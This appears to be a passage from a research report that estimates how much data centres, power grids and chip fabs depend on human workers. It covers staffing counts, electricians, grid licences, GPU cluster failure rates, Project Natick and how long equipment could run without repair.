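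Suppose also that ten people share the two facility operator posts, and any of them can do either job. In an emergency, four could cover both posts by working 12-hour shifts every day, so it would take seven refusals to leave a post empty. Four people couldn't keep that up for long. If each person works 56 hours a week, the posts need six people, and five refusals would leave a gap. The critical refusal share is about 70% in the first days and 50% in a longer dispute.

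If one post needs an electrician and the other a cooling specialist, the ten operators are two groups of five. Four electricians could then leave the electrical post empty in an emergency, and three could do so in a longer dispute. These figures assume that no outsider steps in. Even with the post empty, the equipment keeps running until something breaks that the backups can't handle.

Van Loo describes three sites that show how much the number of people on duty can differ from the number who can run the critical equipment. One had two or three people on every shift, but only two employees in total could operate and maintain that equipment. Working separate shifts, those two could cover less than half the week. Another site had very capable staff but too few of them, and long overtime was tiring them out. At the third, technicians came in two or three days a week, and security guards watched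 the alarms and phoned for help the rest of the time. Van Loo considers this risky, but it shows that a data centre could run for days with no repairer in the building, relying on spare equipment until one arrived.

In the incident reports that data centres send to Uptime, staff both prevent outages and cause incidents. Staff doing maintenance or spotting problems early accounted for 42% of the cases in which a site avoided an outage, and redundant equipment for 38%. Operational causes, such as tired staff or workers who didn't know the system or follow the procedure, accounted for 39% of incidents. If everyone left, these mistakes would stop too, so the first few weeks without staff might go better than the figures on avoided outages suggest. The reports are more than a decade old, and Uptime sells advice on staffing, so the percentages are only a rough guide to data centres today.

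### Uptime's forecast of global staffing

Uptime Institute's *The people challenge* (2020) was the first forecast of how many people the world's data centres would need. It predicted that the workforce would grow from about 2.0 million full-time equivalents in 2019 to nearly 2.3 million in 2025, or around 2% a year. Most would work in operations, and the rest would design and build new sites.

Uptime built the estimate from more than 230 job roles, using interviews with companies that owned about 350 data centres and its own records from nearly 100 countries. It counted the staff that well-run sites would need, whether or not those jobs were filled. Uptime assumed 40-hour weeks and no effect from new automation. It also assumed that most data centres larger than 5,000 square feet needed some staff on site or on call around the clock, including guards, facility engineers, cooling technicians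 and mechanics.

The Virginia figures imply a far smaller workforce. About 80% of the state's industry is in the northern counties, which suggests roughly 6,400 workers there for 13% of reported global capacity. At that rate, the world's large data centres would need about 50,000 permanent staff. Uptime's number is about 40 times higher, partly because it includes builders, designers and corporate planners, and partly because it covers many small data centres that banks, hospitals and other organisations run for their own use. Small sites need more staff for their size because each needs its own electrician and hardware technician. The smaller number is probably closer to the size of the AI workforce, though neither is a good estimate.

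Uptime also couldn't have foreseen the size of the AI boom. Its model assumed that each server rack drew 6 to 8 kilowatts and that denser, liquid-cooled systems would hardly affect the total. Racks of AI processors now draw many times as much power.

In Uptime's 2020 survey, half of the owners and operators had trouble finding qualified candidates. More than a third expected AI to reduce their operations staff within five years, though a larger share expected it to make no difference. In 2019, 45% of respondents had worked in data centres for 20 years or more, and Uptime warned that many senior people would retire at about the same time, sometimes with no successor in place. Replacing them could then take longer. As in chipmaking, difficulty finding candidates is weaker evidence of human leverage.

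### The electricians who build the sites

Electrical subcontractors receive between 45% and 70% of a data centre's construction budget, according to the electricians' union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers. KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders’ need for electricians* (2026) reports that Texas has about 71,000 electricians. The four Texas sites in the table above would employ about 21,000 construction workers at their busiest, counting the 6,400 who were at Abilene each day in September 2025. If a third of those 21,000 were electricians, they would make up about a tenth of the state's electricians, though the four sites won't all peak at once.

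Data centres pay enough to draw electricians away from other work. Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm in Abilene, can pay about $20 an hour, while data centres can offer $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance, according to TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*. In Townhall's *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs* (2026), Wristen says that they pay "at least triple what I can pay" and that one company lost 42 workers in a day. The $35 rate is less than double his, but long hours could bring weekly pay to about triple. A 60-hour week at $35, with time and a half after 40 hours, comes to $2,450, compared with about $800 for a 40-hour week at Wristen's rate.

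The travelling electricians in The Spokesman-Review's *AI, the electricians and the boom towns of Central Washington* commonly work weeks of that length, and some take home as much as $2,800 a week after tax. The usual premium is smaller. The job site Indeed found that hourly installation and maintenance jobs at data centres pay 42% more than similar jobs elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Data Center Gold Rush Sparks Big Paydays for Electricians* (2026).

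Data centre projects compete for workers with each other and with local builders. PYMNTS reports that where several data centres are being built, one project can lure workers from another with a bonus or a larger daily allowance. The Chinese-language IT之家 article *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工，有电气公司一天被挖走 42 人* describes companies drawing workers from all over the United States to remote sites. Many workers move to the next site when one is finished, so a delay at one project could delay the start of another.

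Gene Lantrip, a homebuilder in Abilene, told KSAT that houses took two months longer to build after electricians left for the data centre. He was still able to build, perhaps because some of the electricians stayed.

Replacing electricians quickly is hard but possible. About 20,000 leave the trade in the United States each year, and one in three is between 50 and 70. Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences, which brings in experienced workers but takes them from other states. A union in northern Virginia told JLARC that its apprentice intake had grown from 300 to 500 per course. Meta offers a four-week course, which the unions say produces less rounded workers than a four-year apprenticeship, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*. Both kinds of training may be useful,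 since someone with four weeks' training could pull cable under supervision but couldn't take charge of a high-voltage installation.

Like other builders, these electricians can delay only new capacity. Even that may be difficult where they are best organised, because project labour agreements usually forbid strikes until the project is finished. Around 700 union tradespeople will work under such an agreement at the Stargate site in Michigan (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*).

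The construction boom may also weaken the permanent staff's bargaining position later. Business Report describes worries that the end of the boom will leave too many skilled workers looking for jobs. Some of them would have installed a data centre's power and cooling systems, so they could replace its permanent electricians during a strike far sooner than a new apprentice could.

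## Workforce counts in electricity supply

About 192,000 people run America's power plants, direct the flow of electricity or repair the equipment that carries it. The total combines five occupations from three Bureau of Labor Statistics profiles: *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, *Electrical and Electronics Installers and Repairers*, and *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. The line workers' figure is for 2024 and the others are for 2025.

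| Group | US jobs | What they do hour by hour | What their absence would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators (except nuclear) | 29,800 | Start, stop and adjust generators; watch for faults | Restarts after a fault, and changes in output |
| Nuclear reactor operators | 5,200 | Control the reactor's output; investigate abnormal readings | The reactor, which can't legally run without them |
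| Distributors and dispatchers | 8,600 | Monitor power flows; order switching; respond to failures | Rerouting around faults and planned maintenance |
| Powerhouse, substation and relay repairers | 20,900 | Test and mend electrical equipment in power stations and substations | The return of failed equipment to service |
| Line workers | 127,400 | Inspect, build and repair power lines | Repairs after storms, and new connections |

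At 4.8 people per post, the 8,600 dispatchers could fill about 1,800 round-the-clock posts. Some balance supply and demand across a region, while others manage one utility's local network. Automatic controls handle second-to-second changes. The dispatchers plan for the coming hours, decide when a line can be switched off for maintenance and reroute power around faults. If they all left, the power might stay on for a while. But a failed line or transformer can overload neighbouring equipment, and nobody would be there to stop the outage from spreading.

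If the line workers and relay repairers were gone, hardly anyone would notice on a calm day. (A relay detects a fault and triggers the circuit breaker that isolates it.) The damage would build up gradually as equipment failed, or happen all at once in a storm.

The bureau expects the number of plant operators to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, and the number of reactor operators by 6%, partly because modern control rooms automate some of their tasks. It expects the number of dispatchers to grow by 1%, relay repairers by 10%, and line workers by 7% over a period starting in 2024. If these projections are right, the grid will depend less on people whose absence matters within hours and more on those whose absence matters over weeks or months.

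The International Energy Agency's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025) puts the world's energy workforce at 76 million in 2024. About 22.6 million work in electricity, according to Power Peak Digest. The United States generates roughly a seventh of the world's electricity, so at American staffing levels the five occupations would need about 1.3 million people worldwide. Some countries use more labour than the United States, but people who build power plants or work in offices probably account for most of the gap between 1.3 million and 22.6 million. Solar power alone accounted for half of the electricity jobs added since 2019, and much of that work is construction, so the 22.6 million figure is a poor guide to how many people it takes to keep existing plants running.

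### Certificates and licences

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. One of them, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires a certified person in every post that controls the grid in real time. The rule covers three kinds of organisation: balancing authorities, which match generation to demand; transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines; and reliability coordinators, which oversee a wider region and can direct the other two.

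To become certified, an operator must pass one of four exams, which NERC bases on a survey of the work that certified operators do. The certificate lasts three years, and holders renew it through continuing education, according to *System Operator Certification (SOC)*, an entry in O*NET OnLine, a US government database of occupations.

The exams cover reliability standards and the general principles of running a power system, so a certificate should be useful in more than one control room. A newcomer would still have to learn the local network and software, which takes months at the New York grid operator described earlier. The rule limits who can legally serve as a substitute, but a government that badly wanted the grid staffed could presumably suspend it.

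Nuclear licences are more restrictive. Reactor operators usually start in unlicensed jobs at a plant, then train for an exam set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The licence is valid only at that plant, so an operator who moves has to qualify again. The national total of 5,200 therefore overstates the number of people who could take over any one reactor.

The United States has about 95 reactors, an average of 55 operators each. Federal rules require at least four licensed people on shift at a plant with one running reactor. If each person worked 54 hours a week, 13 people could fill those four posts around the clock, so 43 of the 55 would have to refuse before a post was left empty. That critical refusal share, nearly 80%, is well above the 50% in the earlier example of a data centre with ten facility operators. But two of the four must hold a senior licence, and if few of the 55 do,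 a much smaller group could leave a gap by refusing. Managers with current licences could fill some of it.

### Training, turnover and age

Plant operators and dispatchers need several years of training and on-site experience to become fully competent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Line workers take three or four years to be able to do most tasks without supervision. Relay repairers may start as electricians and learn from an experienced technician for a period that varies by employer.

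These figures apply to people who start with little relevant experience, so they are an upper limit on R for a small crew. An owner who loses 20 operators will first look for experienced replacements. The limit matters more when a large part of an occupation leaves at once, because employers can't all fill their vacancies by recruiting from each other.

Normal turnover gives an idea of how fast the industry can train replacements. The bureau projects 3,400 openings a year for plant operators and dispatchers, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. That means nearly 8% of the workforce leaves each year, and the system keeps running. Line work has about 10,700 openings a year, including some from growth. Employers would need a little over a year's normal intake to replace a tenth of line workers if they quit, and six years' intake to replace half, unless higher pay brought former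 line workers back or filled more training places.

Power companies already have ways to move line workers between areas. Crews travel to storm-hit areas and work long hours for days at a time. Firms that build utility systems, rather than utilities themselves, employ 30% of line workers. In a local labour dispute, a utility could bring in such crews as substitutes within days if they were willing to come.

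Relay repairers are harder to replace in large numbers. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* shows that 66% of them work for utilities, which leaves roughly 7,000 elsewhere. The country has 821,000 electricians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about 39 for every relay repairer. Relay repairers earn a median of $103,020 a year, compared with $63,190 for electricians, so employers should be able to attract applicants. But an electrician would still have to learn to test and set protective equipment, and a mistake in that work can cut power to a large area or leave a fault connected.

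The energy industry has an older workforce than the economy as a whole. The IEA's *Executive summary* of its 2025 employment report gives the number of workers nearing retirement for each young person entering:

| Workforce | Nearing retirement per young worker |
|---|---|
| World economy | 1.2 |
| Grid jobs, worldwide | 1.4 |
| Nuclear jobs, worldwide | 1.7 |
| All energy jobs, advanced economies | 2.4 |

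The last figure may be less alarming than it looks, because it counts only workers under 25 as young. People often enter skilled energy jobs after an apprenticeship, a degree or service in the navy, so a healthy occupation could have few workers under 25. In the United States, plant operators and dispatchers were 42.5 years old on average in 2024, according to Data USA's *Power plant operators, distributors, & dispatchers*, and its page on *Electrical powerline installers & repairers* gives an average of 38.8 for line workers. Neither average suggests that most of the workforce is about to retire, although an average could hide a group of older workers who know the oldest equipment.

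Retirement is also gradual. It can lengthen R, because filling retirees' jobs uses up trained people who would otherwise be available. The IEA expects two of every three new energy hires up to 2035 to replace someone who has retired. But for some years after workers retire, a utility in trouble could offer them temporary contracts, though their certificates might have lapsed.

More than half of the 700 energy firms, unions and training institutions in the IEA's survey reported critical hiring bottlenecks. As with chip technicians, this is weak evidence that workers have leverage. Pay in the nuclear industry rose by 3.2% in 2025, which suggests that employers weren't desperate for staff. Nearly half of the companies said they had recruited from neighbouring industries or trained more people themselves. The IEA estimates that about two-thirds of oil and gas supply workers have the basic skills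 to move into other energy jobs after retraining.

AI has done little to reduce the need for these workers so far. According to the IEA, energy companies use AI mostly to speed up permits, improve safety and train staff, while construction, operation and maintenance remain largely manual. Automated inspection may eventually reduce some of that work.

### Supplying one gigawatt

Suppose a data centre draws a steady gigawatt (GW), somewhat less than OpenAI's Abilene site is due to have. At the staffing rates for Virginia and Abilene, between 800 and 1,600 people would work there. Many others would help supply its electricity.

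American power plants generate about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 500 GW. Spreading the 192,000 workers evenly over that output gives

192,000 / 500 ≈ 380 workers per GW,

of whom about 255 are line workers, 87 are operators or dispatchers and 42 are relay repairers. The data centre's real share would be smaller. Most line workers look after the local networks that serve homes and shops, whereas a site of this size takes its power directly from the high-voltage grid. And the number of dispatchers depends more on how many control rooms there are than on how much electricity passes through them.

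The number of people who work at a power plant depends mostly on its technology. The staffing rates in the next table are round-number assumptions that should be roughly right for large, modern American plants, but individual plants could easily differ by a factor of two.

| Supply | Capacity for a steady 1 GW | Assumed staff per GW of capacity | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1.1 GW | 600 | 660 |
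| Gas | 1.25 GW, with a spare unit | 40 | 50 |
| Solar | 4 GW | 30 | 120 |
| Batteries to go with the solar | 4 GW, storing four hours' output | 10 | 40 |

Nuclear plants need by far the most people, but only about a tenth of them operate the reactor. The others include guards, maintenance crews, engineers and radiation specialists. A strike by the operators alone could shut the plant, so the other 600 workers add little to the operators' leverage, although the law also requires some of those jobs.

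A gas plant of this size might have three to five operators on shift, and the rest of its 50 staff would mostly maintain the equipment during the day. The national average is higher, at about 73 operators for each gigawatt that non-nuclear plants produce. That average includes coal plants, small plants and plants that stand idle much of the year. About 30% of operators don't work for utilities.

Solar panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so the data centre would need 4 GW of them. The batteries could power it through an average night but not through a run of dark winter days. Under these assumptions, solar and batteries would need about three times as many people as gas, but those workers would probably have less leverage. Hardly anyone has to be on site at night, there is no fuel to deliver, and a broken inverter (which converts the panels' current for the grid)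 affects only a small part of the output, whereas one turbine at a gas plant may supply a third of the power.

### Transformers and turbines

Utilities also depend on a few skills that they mostly buy from other firms, such as making large power transformers. These change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and big customers, and can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Manufacturers usually design them for a particular site, and skilled workers wind much of the copper inside by hand. Several dozen firms worldwide can make them, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and HD Hyundai Electric. In 2024 and 2025, American buyers commonly waited two to four years for a large one.

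The wait for a transformer is a poor measure of the winders' leverage, because most of it is spent in a factory's queue. A strike at one manufacturer would make the queue longer, but installed transformers often last 30 or 40 years and would keep working. The strike would delay new data centres first. It would threaten an existing one only if its transformer failed and there was no spare.

Repair is more urgent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes power transformer repairers in its count of 20,900 powerhouse, substation and relay repairers but doesn't give a separate figure for them. They can replace many transformer parts at the substation, but a transformer with damaged windings usually has to go to a specialised workshop. That requires heavy transport and people who can rebuild the transformer.

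Large gas turbines come from fewer firms, mostly GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. By 2025, customers placing new orders often expected delivery around the end of the decade. All three firms also service the turbines they sell, usually under long-term contracts. Their field engineers open the machine, inspect the parts exposed to hot gas and replace worn ones. A turbine in continuous use may go three or four years between major inspections, so if the engineers walked out, most owners would have plenty of time to find someone else.

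That someone would often be an independent repair firm, since several service older turbine models. The newest models are harder for them to service, because the maker may be the only source of certain blades and control software. The maker's engineers are then in a similar position to ASML's field service engineers, except that a plant owner can buy the next machine from two other manufacturers. Unlike a fab, the owner can also replace the lost output in the meantime by buying power from another supplier, if the plant has a grid connection.

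### Generating power on site

Some data centre developers are building their own power plants, often because they can't get a large enough grid connection in time. Abilene's planned staff, for example, include turbine operators. An owner with on-site generation depends less on dispatchers and line workers, and more on a small crew, the turbine's manufacturer and the gas supply.

The effect depends on whether the site also has a grid connection that can carry the full load. If it does, either source can keep the computers running, so a strike at the plant alone would achieve little. To shut the site down, the plant's operators and the grid's would have to stop work at the same time, and they have different employers. Without a grid connection, the plant's crew could shut the site down by themselves.

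A plant with no grid connection might have 15 operators sharing three round-the-clock posts. Nine people working 56 hours a week each could fill those posts, so it would take seven refusals to leave a gap. Seven colleagues who see each other every day may find it much easier to agree on a refusal than thousands of grid workers spread over several states. They would also be easier to identify and replace. The country has almost 30,000 non-nuclear plant operators, and no federal licence ties them to one plant, though some states require their own licences. Hiring 50 experienced people at double the median wage of $102,040 would cost the owner only about $5 million extra a year.

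The owner might hire such people in weeks, but they would need longer to learn the plant. An isolated power plant is also harder to run than one on a large grid, because it has to match every change in the data centre's demand by itself. AI training can make that demand swing sharply as thousands of processors start and stop together. Batteries and automatic controls absorb the fastest swings, but they also need people to maintain them.

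Using several smaller turbines instead of one or two large ones makes the site less vulnerable to a single breakdown and lets the owner keep a spare, but it also creates more routine maintenance. Spare turbines don't help if the gas supply stops. Few plants can store much gas, so most depend from hour to hour on a pipeline company's control room and on the crews who maintain its compressors. The count of 192,000 doesn't include any of these workers.

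## Failure and repair records: how long the machines run unattended

When Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, something stopped the job every three hours on average. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that run. Meta had planned 47 of the interruptions, such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
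| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU memory (the high-bandwidth kind) | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

Meta's table lists faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The same error puts all GPU problems at 58.7% instead of 64%.

Meta's engineers had to do major manual work only three times in the 54 days. Software handled the other interruptions, mostly by restarting the job from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its progress). The cluster spent over 90% of its time on useful training, so the average interruption can't have taken up more than about 17 minutes. The three cases matter more for human leverage than the 419 interruptions do, because without engineers the run would have lasted about 18 days on average before hitting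 a problem the software couldn't handle.

### Newer clusters

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of logs from two of Meta's research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers a much smaller South Korean cluster of Blackwell B200 chips in late 2025.

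| Cluster or job | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| RSC-1 | 16,000 | 6.5 |
| RSC-2 | 8,000 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 |
| South Korean cluster | 504 | 4.9 |
| Later Meta job | 32,000 | 2.3 |

At these rates, a server fails between 0.8 and 2.4 times a year. The teams count failures differently, so small differences in the table mean little. Heavier use may also raise failure rates. Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often in RSC-1 as in RSC-2, and Kokolis and colleagues suspect that RSC-1's workloads put more strain on them.

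In the 32,000-GPU job, software handled most hardware faults by removing the server. It did worse with numerical errors, in which a chip produces a wrong result, often without warning. These caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. If the job ran on about 4,000 servers, 678 interruptions would occur over around ten weeks, so one of these faulty servers would appear roughly every ten days. Without engineers to look for them, the run might have continued to use as much power as before while training a damaged model.

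Automation also left some failures unresolved in two other records. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), software resolved 89 of 99 failures during a reinforcement learning run. Staff intervened in some of the other ten, for example to stop a program that kept crashing. Lablup's software retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes, but only four of 12 series of retries got the job running again. Manual recovery worked even less often, about one time in eight, which suggests that some of these faults were hard to fix.

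### How fast GPUs would run down

The Llama 3 log allows a rough calculation of what would happen if nobody repaired anything. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 148 + 72 = 220 interruptions. Spread over 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, that gives an annual failure rate of

λ = 220 / (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9% per GPU. If failures are independent and the rate stays constant, the share of GPUs that have had no failure after t years is e^(−0.09t). That is 91% after one year and 64% after five. An eight-GPU server is untouched only if all eight of its GPUs are, so the share of untouched servers falls much faster, to e^(−8 × 0.09) ≈ 49% after one year and 3% after five.

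Many of the other GPUs and servers would still work, because an interruption is not always a permanent fault. According to figures cited in *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year with 128 V100 GPUs, in which 50 of 58 incidents needed only a restart or reboot. The other eight needed new parts, but only one of those parts was a GPU, so less than 1% of the GPUs failed permanently even though they were several generations out of date.

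Servers also break for reasons other than their GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of servers and nobody repaired them, between 54% and 78% would still be working after a year and between 5% and 30% after five.

The Titan supercomputer provides a longer record. According to *SSH-Net* (2026), 1,127 of its 19,319 GPUs first failed by losing their connection to the server and 3,093 by a memory error that the chip couldn't correct. That is 22% of the GPUs over nearly seven years, or at least 3.5% a year, and the true rate must be higher because many of the GPUs weren't in use for the whole period. Titan's chips are far older than those in the Llama 3 cluster, but the two rates are close enough to make 9% believable.

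Real failure rates vary over time, and failures are correlated. RSC-1's failure rate moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day as driver bugs and bad network links came and went. In the South Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. If a few bad machines cause much of the trouble, the rest should last longer than the calculation suggests. Newer chips may have the opposite effect. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. But newer chips are better at confining an error to one program, so more of these errors end with a restart than with a repair.

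### Why training stops before serving does

In most large training jobs, every GPU works on its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others before any of them can go on. If one stops, thousands wait. When a job has n parts that each fail at rate λ, the average time to the first failure is

1 / (nλ),

so doubling the number of GPUs halves the time. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on eight GPUs ran for 47.7 days on average before failing, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. (Both times are shorter than the rates in the table above imply, perhaps because they include more kinds of failure.) They projected that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes.

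Even very reliable parts cause frequent failures at that scale. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail within half an hour. Five years may be too pessimistic, though. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites data from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month. At that rate, one of 100,000 links would fail about every 13 hours.

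Serving a finished model to users is much less sensitive to faults, because the operator runs many separate copies and a fault in one hardly affects the others. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes a system in which each copy usually ran on eight GPUs or fewer. The operators recorded 5,762 restarts, about 46 a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. Most of the faults left the GPUs usable.

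If half the servers broke, the service could still handle about half its users, or all of them more slowly. So if repairers refused to work, they might stop a company's training of its next model within weeks, but the company could keep running its current model for much longer.

### Spare servers and software that works around failures

Restarting gets harder as jobs grow. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which can leave as little as 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. These failures are more frequent than the job's size alone would explain. If each server has eight GPUs, the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job would imply one failure every 50 minutes at this size.

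Finding a replacement GPU can add up to five minutes to a restart. Meta can avoid most of that wait by keeping a few GPUs on standby. Its newer software divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group drops out, and the group rejoins when it has recovered. In tests on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of useful time to 80%.

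Standby servers also delay the need for repairs. The South Korean cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares. At IBM's failure rates, between 1.2 and 3 of the 60 would break each month, so the spares would last between 1 and 2.5 months. After that, training could continue more slowly on fewer servers, if the software allowed it.

The longer servers stay out of action, the more spares an owner needs. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a system with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois, over 855 days. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. Even so, the team estimated that a larger system of this kind would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures, or about a quarter of that if availability rose to 99.9%.

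Delta had staff to keep availability that high. Some errors required a manual reset or reboot, and one recovery took 23 hours. During a test period, a memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring system triggered a reset. Better software could have prevented that delay, and an operator can usually reset a GPU remotely. Replacing a broken part still requires a person or a repair robot on site.

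### Project Natick

Microsoft ran servers for two years with nobody on site. In 2018 it sank a sealed container holding 864 servers in 12 racks off Orkney in Scotland, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. Seawater cooled the servers, and Microsoft filled the container with nitrogen, which corrodes equipment less than oxygen does. Eight servers failed, which is less than 1% of the total even using TechRadar's lower count of 855.

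Microsoft's *Project Natick* puts the underwater servers' failure rate at one-eighth that of a control group on land. That would mean about 7% of the control group failed, or nearly 4% a year. Ben Cutler, who led the project, thinks the underwater servers did better because nobody was there to disturb them, according to TechRadar. The nitrogen may also have helped. Microsoft changed both conditions at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

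The failure rate was low enough that repairs weren't worthwhile. Cutler had calculated how many servers could fail before the underwater design did worse than one on land, and he says in Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft: Servers in Our Underwater Data Center Are Super-Reliable* that the result was "considerably better than that". An owner who wanted to depend less on repairers could make the same calculation, buy extra servers and leave the broken ones unrepaired.

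It is much less clear that this would work for AI. Eight failures is a small sample, and the servers were ordinary models from before the AI boom. Current AI racks draw far more power, and many rely on pumps, hoses and metal plates to carry liquid past each chip. A leak or a blocked filter could stop a whole rack. The container also depended on an outside electricity supply that other people maintained. At Natick's failure rate, 98% of servers would still be working after five years, compared with 5–30% at IBM's, but the two differ in hardware, workload and surroundings. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of liquid-cooled AI servers.

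Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations, said that "it worked" but that she isn't building undersea data centres anywhere (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*).

### Cooling, backup power and transformers

A fault in a shared system, unlike a broken server, can stop everything at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, and GPU faults caused none of them. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from power fluctuations during a tornado. The six outages not caused by maintenance happened about once every five months, and staff had to restart the system.

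ByteDance's repair tickets for a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs also include faults in the building. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 13% of the tickets to the facility or its environment, 41% to hardware and 46% to software.

Maintenance schedules give some idea of how long the shared systems could last. The intervals in this table are typical round figures, and actual intervals vary with climate, design and manufacturer.

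| System | Typical maintenance | Effect of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Air cooling | New filters every few months; yearly service for chillers | Cooling gradually weakens |
| Evaporative cooling | Water treatment checks every week or month | Scale and bacteria build up over weeks or months |
| Liquid cooling | Coolant and filter checks every few months | Blockages or corrosion reduce the flow |
| Backup generators | Monthly test run; new oil and filters each year | Generators are less likely to start in an emergency |
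| Backup batteries | Tests once or more a year; replacement after 4 to 15 years | Batteries may fail before the generators start |
| Transformers | Yearly oil test; larger inspections every few years | Faults develop unnoticed, usually over years |

Machines rarely stop the day after a missed maintenance date. Maintenance intervals include a safety margin, so they are usually much shorter than the time to failure.

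Spare equipment protects data centres from breakdowns, but the protection depends heavily on repair. Suppose a cooling system has five pumps and needs four, and each pump breaks once every five years on average. If a technician fixes a broken pump within a week, two will be out at the same time only about once in 65 years. If nobody fixes them, on average the first pump breaks after one year and the second 1.25 years later, so the system fails after 2.25 years.

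A large site has many such groups of pumps, fans and power units. If it has 20 groups and nobody repairs them, there is an even chance that at least one fails within about four months. That might affect only one hall, and operators could reduce the load to keep the others running. But it suggests that an unattended data centre would start to lose shared equipment within months, while most of its chips still worked.

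A grid failure would considerably shorten the time a data centre can run unattended. Backup batteries usually last only the few minutes that generators need to start, and many sites store enough generator fuel for one to three days before they need deliveries. A large transformer, by contrast, may have only about a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year.

### Fab machines

Lithography machines need far more frequent attention than servers. The newest kind, high-NA EUV, uses wider optics to print finer patterns. In February 2026, these machines were available 80% of the time and could still be out of service for long periods after a customer had accepted them, according to van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* (2026). By July, availability had reached 84%. ASML was aiming for 90%, the level chipmakers need for mass production, by the end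 of the year, according to van Gerven's *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (2026).

Even at 90%, a machine is out of action for almost 17 hours a week. If A is its availability and D the average length of a stop, the average time it runs between stops is

D × A / (1 − A).

If each stop lasts one day, a machine with 84% availability runs for about five days between stops, and one with 90% availability runs for about nine. At the same availability, shorter stops would have to be more frequent. Some stops are for scheduled maintenance, which a fab could postpone in an emergency, so a machine might run for a few weeks without engineers. Standard EUV machines are already in mass production and presumably reach about 90% availability, but they would need far higher availability to run unattended for months.

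ASML's *Our business strategy* says that about 95% of issues are resolved locally, by a first-line team or by second-line engineers who specialise in certain parts of the machine. The rest go to a regional support network. A fab that lost contact with ASML's regional experts but kept the local engineers could therefore solve most of its problems, at least until it ran out of parts or had a problem that needed the regional experts.

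Other fab machines need regular care too. Etching and deposition leave residue inside the chamber, and technicians typically open it for cleaning every few weeks or months. A fab has many machines of each type, so output would fall gradually as machines failed. But a wafer takes months to make, so if all the machines for any one step failed within weeks, the fab would never finish most of the wafers it had started. Chinese fabs that lost their equipment makers' engineers are a more direct test of how long a plant can keep running.

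### Time to failure by layer

All the measurements except Natick's come from systems with repair staff on hand, so they show how often something goes wrong but only indirectly how long a system would last without people. When several layers depend on each other, the system can run only until the first one fails. For example, a hall without cooling can't use its GPUs even if they still work.

| Layer | Time to failure | What happens then | Measured or inferred |
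|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | Software restarts the job | Estimated from Meta's data, with staff present |
| Training on 16,384 GPUs | 3 hours | Software restarts the job | Measured, with staff present |
| Backup generators in a grid failure | 1 to 3 days | Fuel runs out | Inferred from typical fuel stocks |
| EUV machine | Days to a few weeks | The machine needs adjustment or repair | Inferred from availability |
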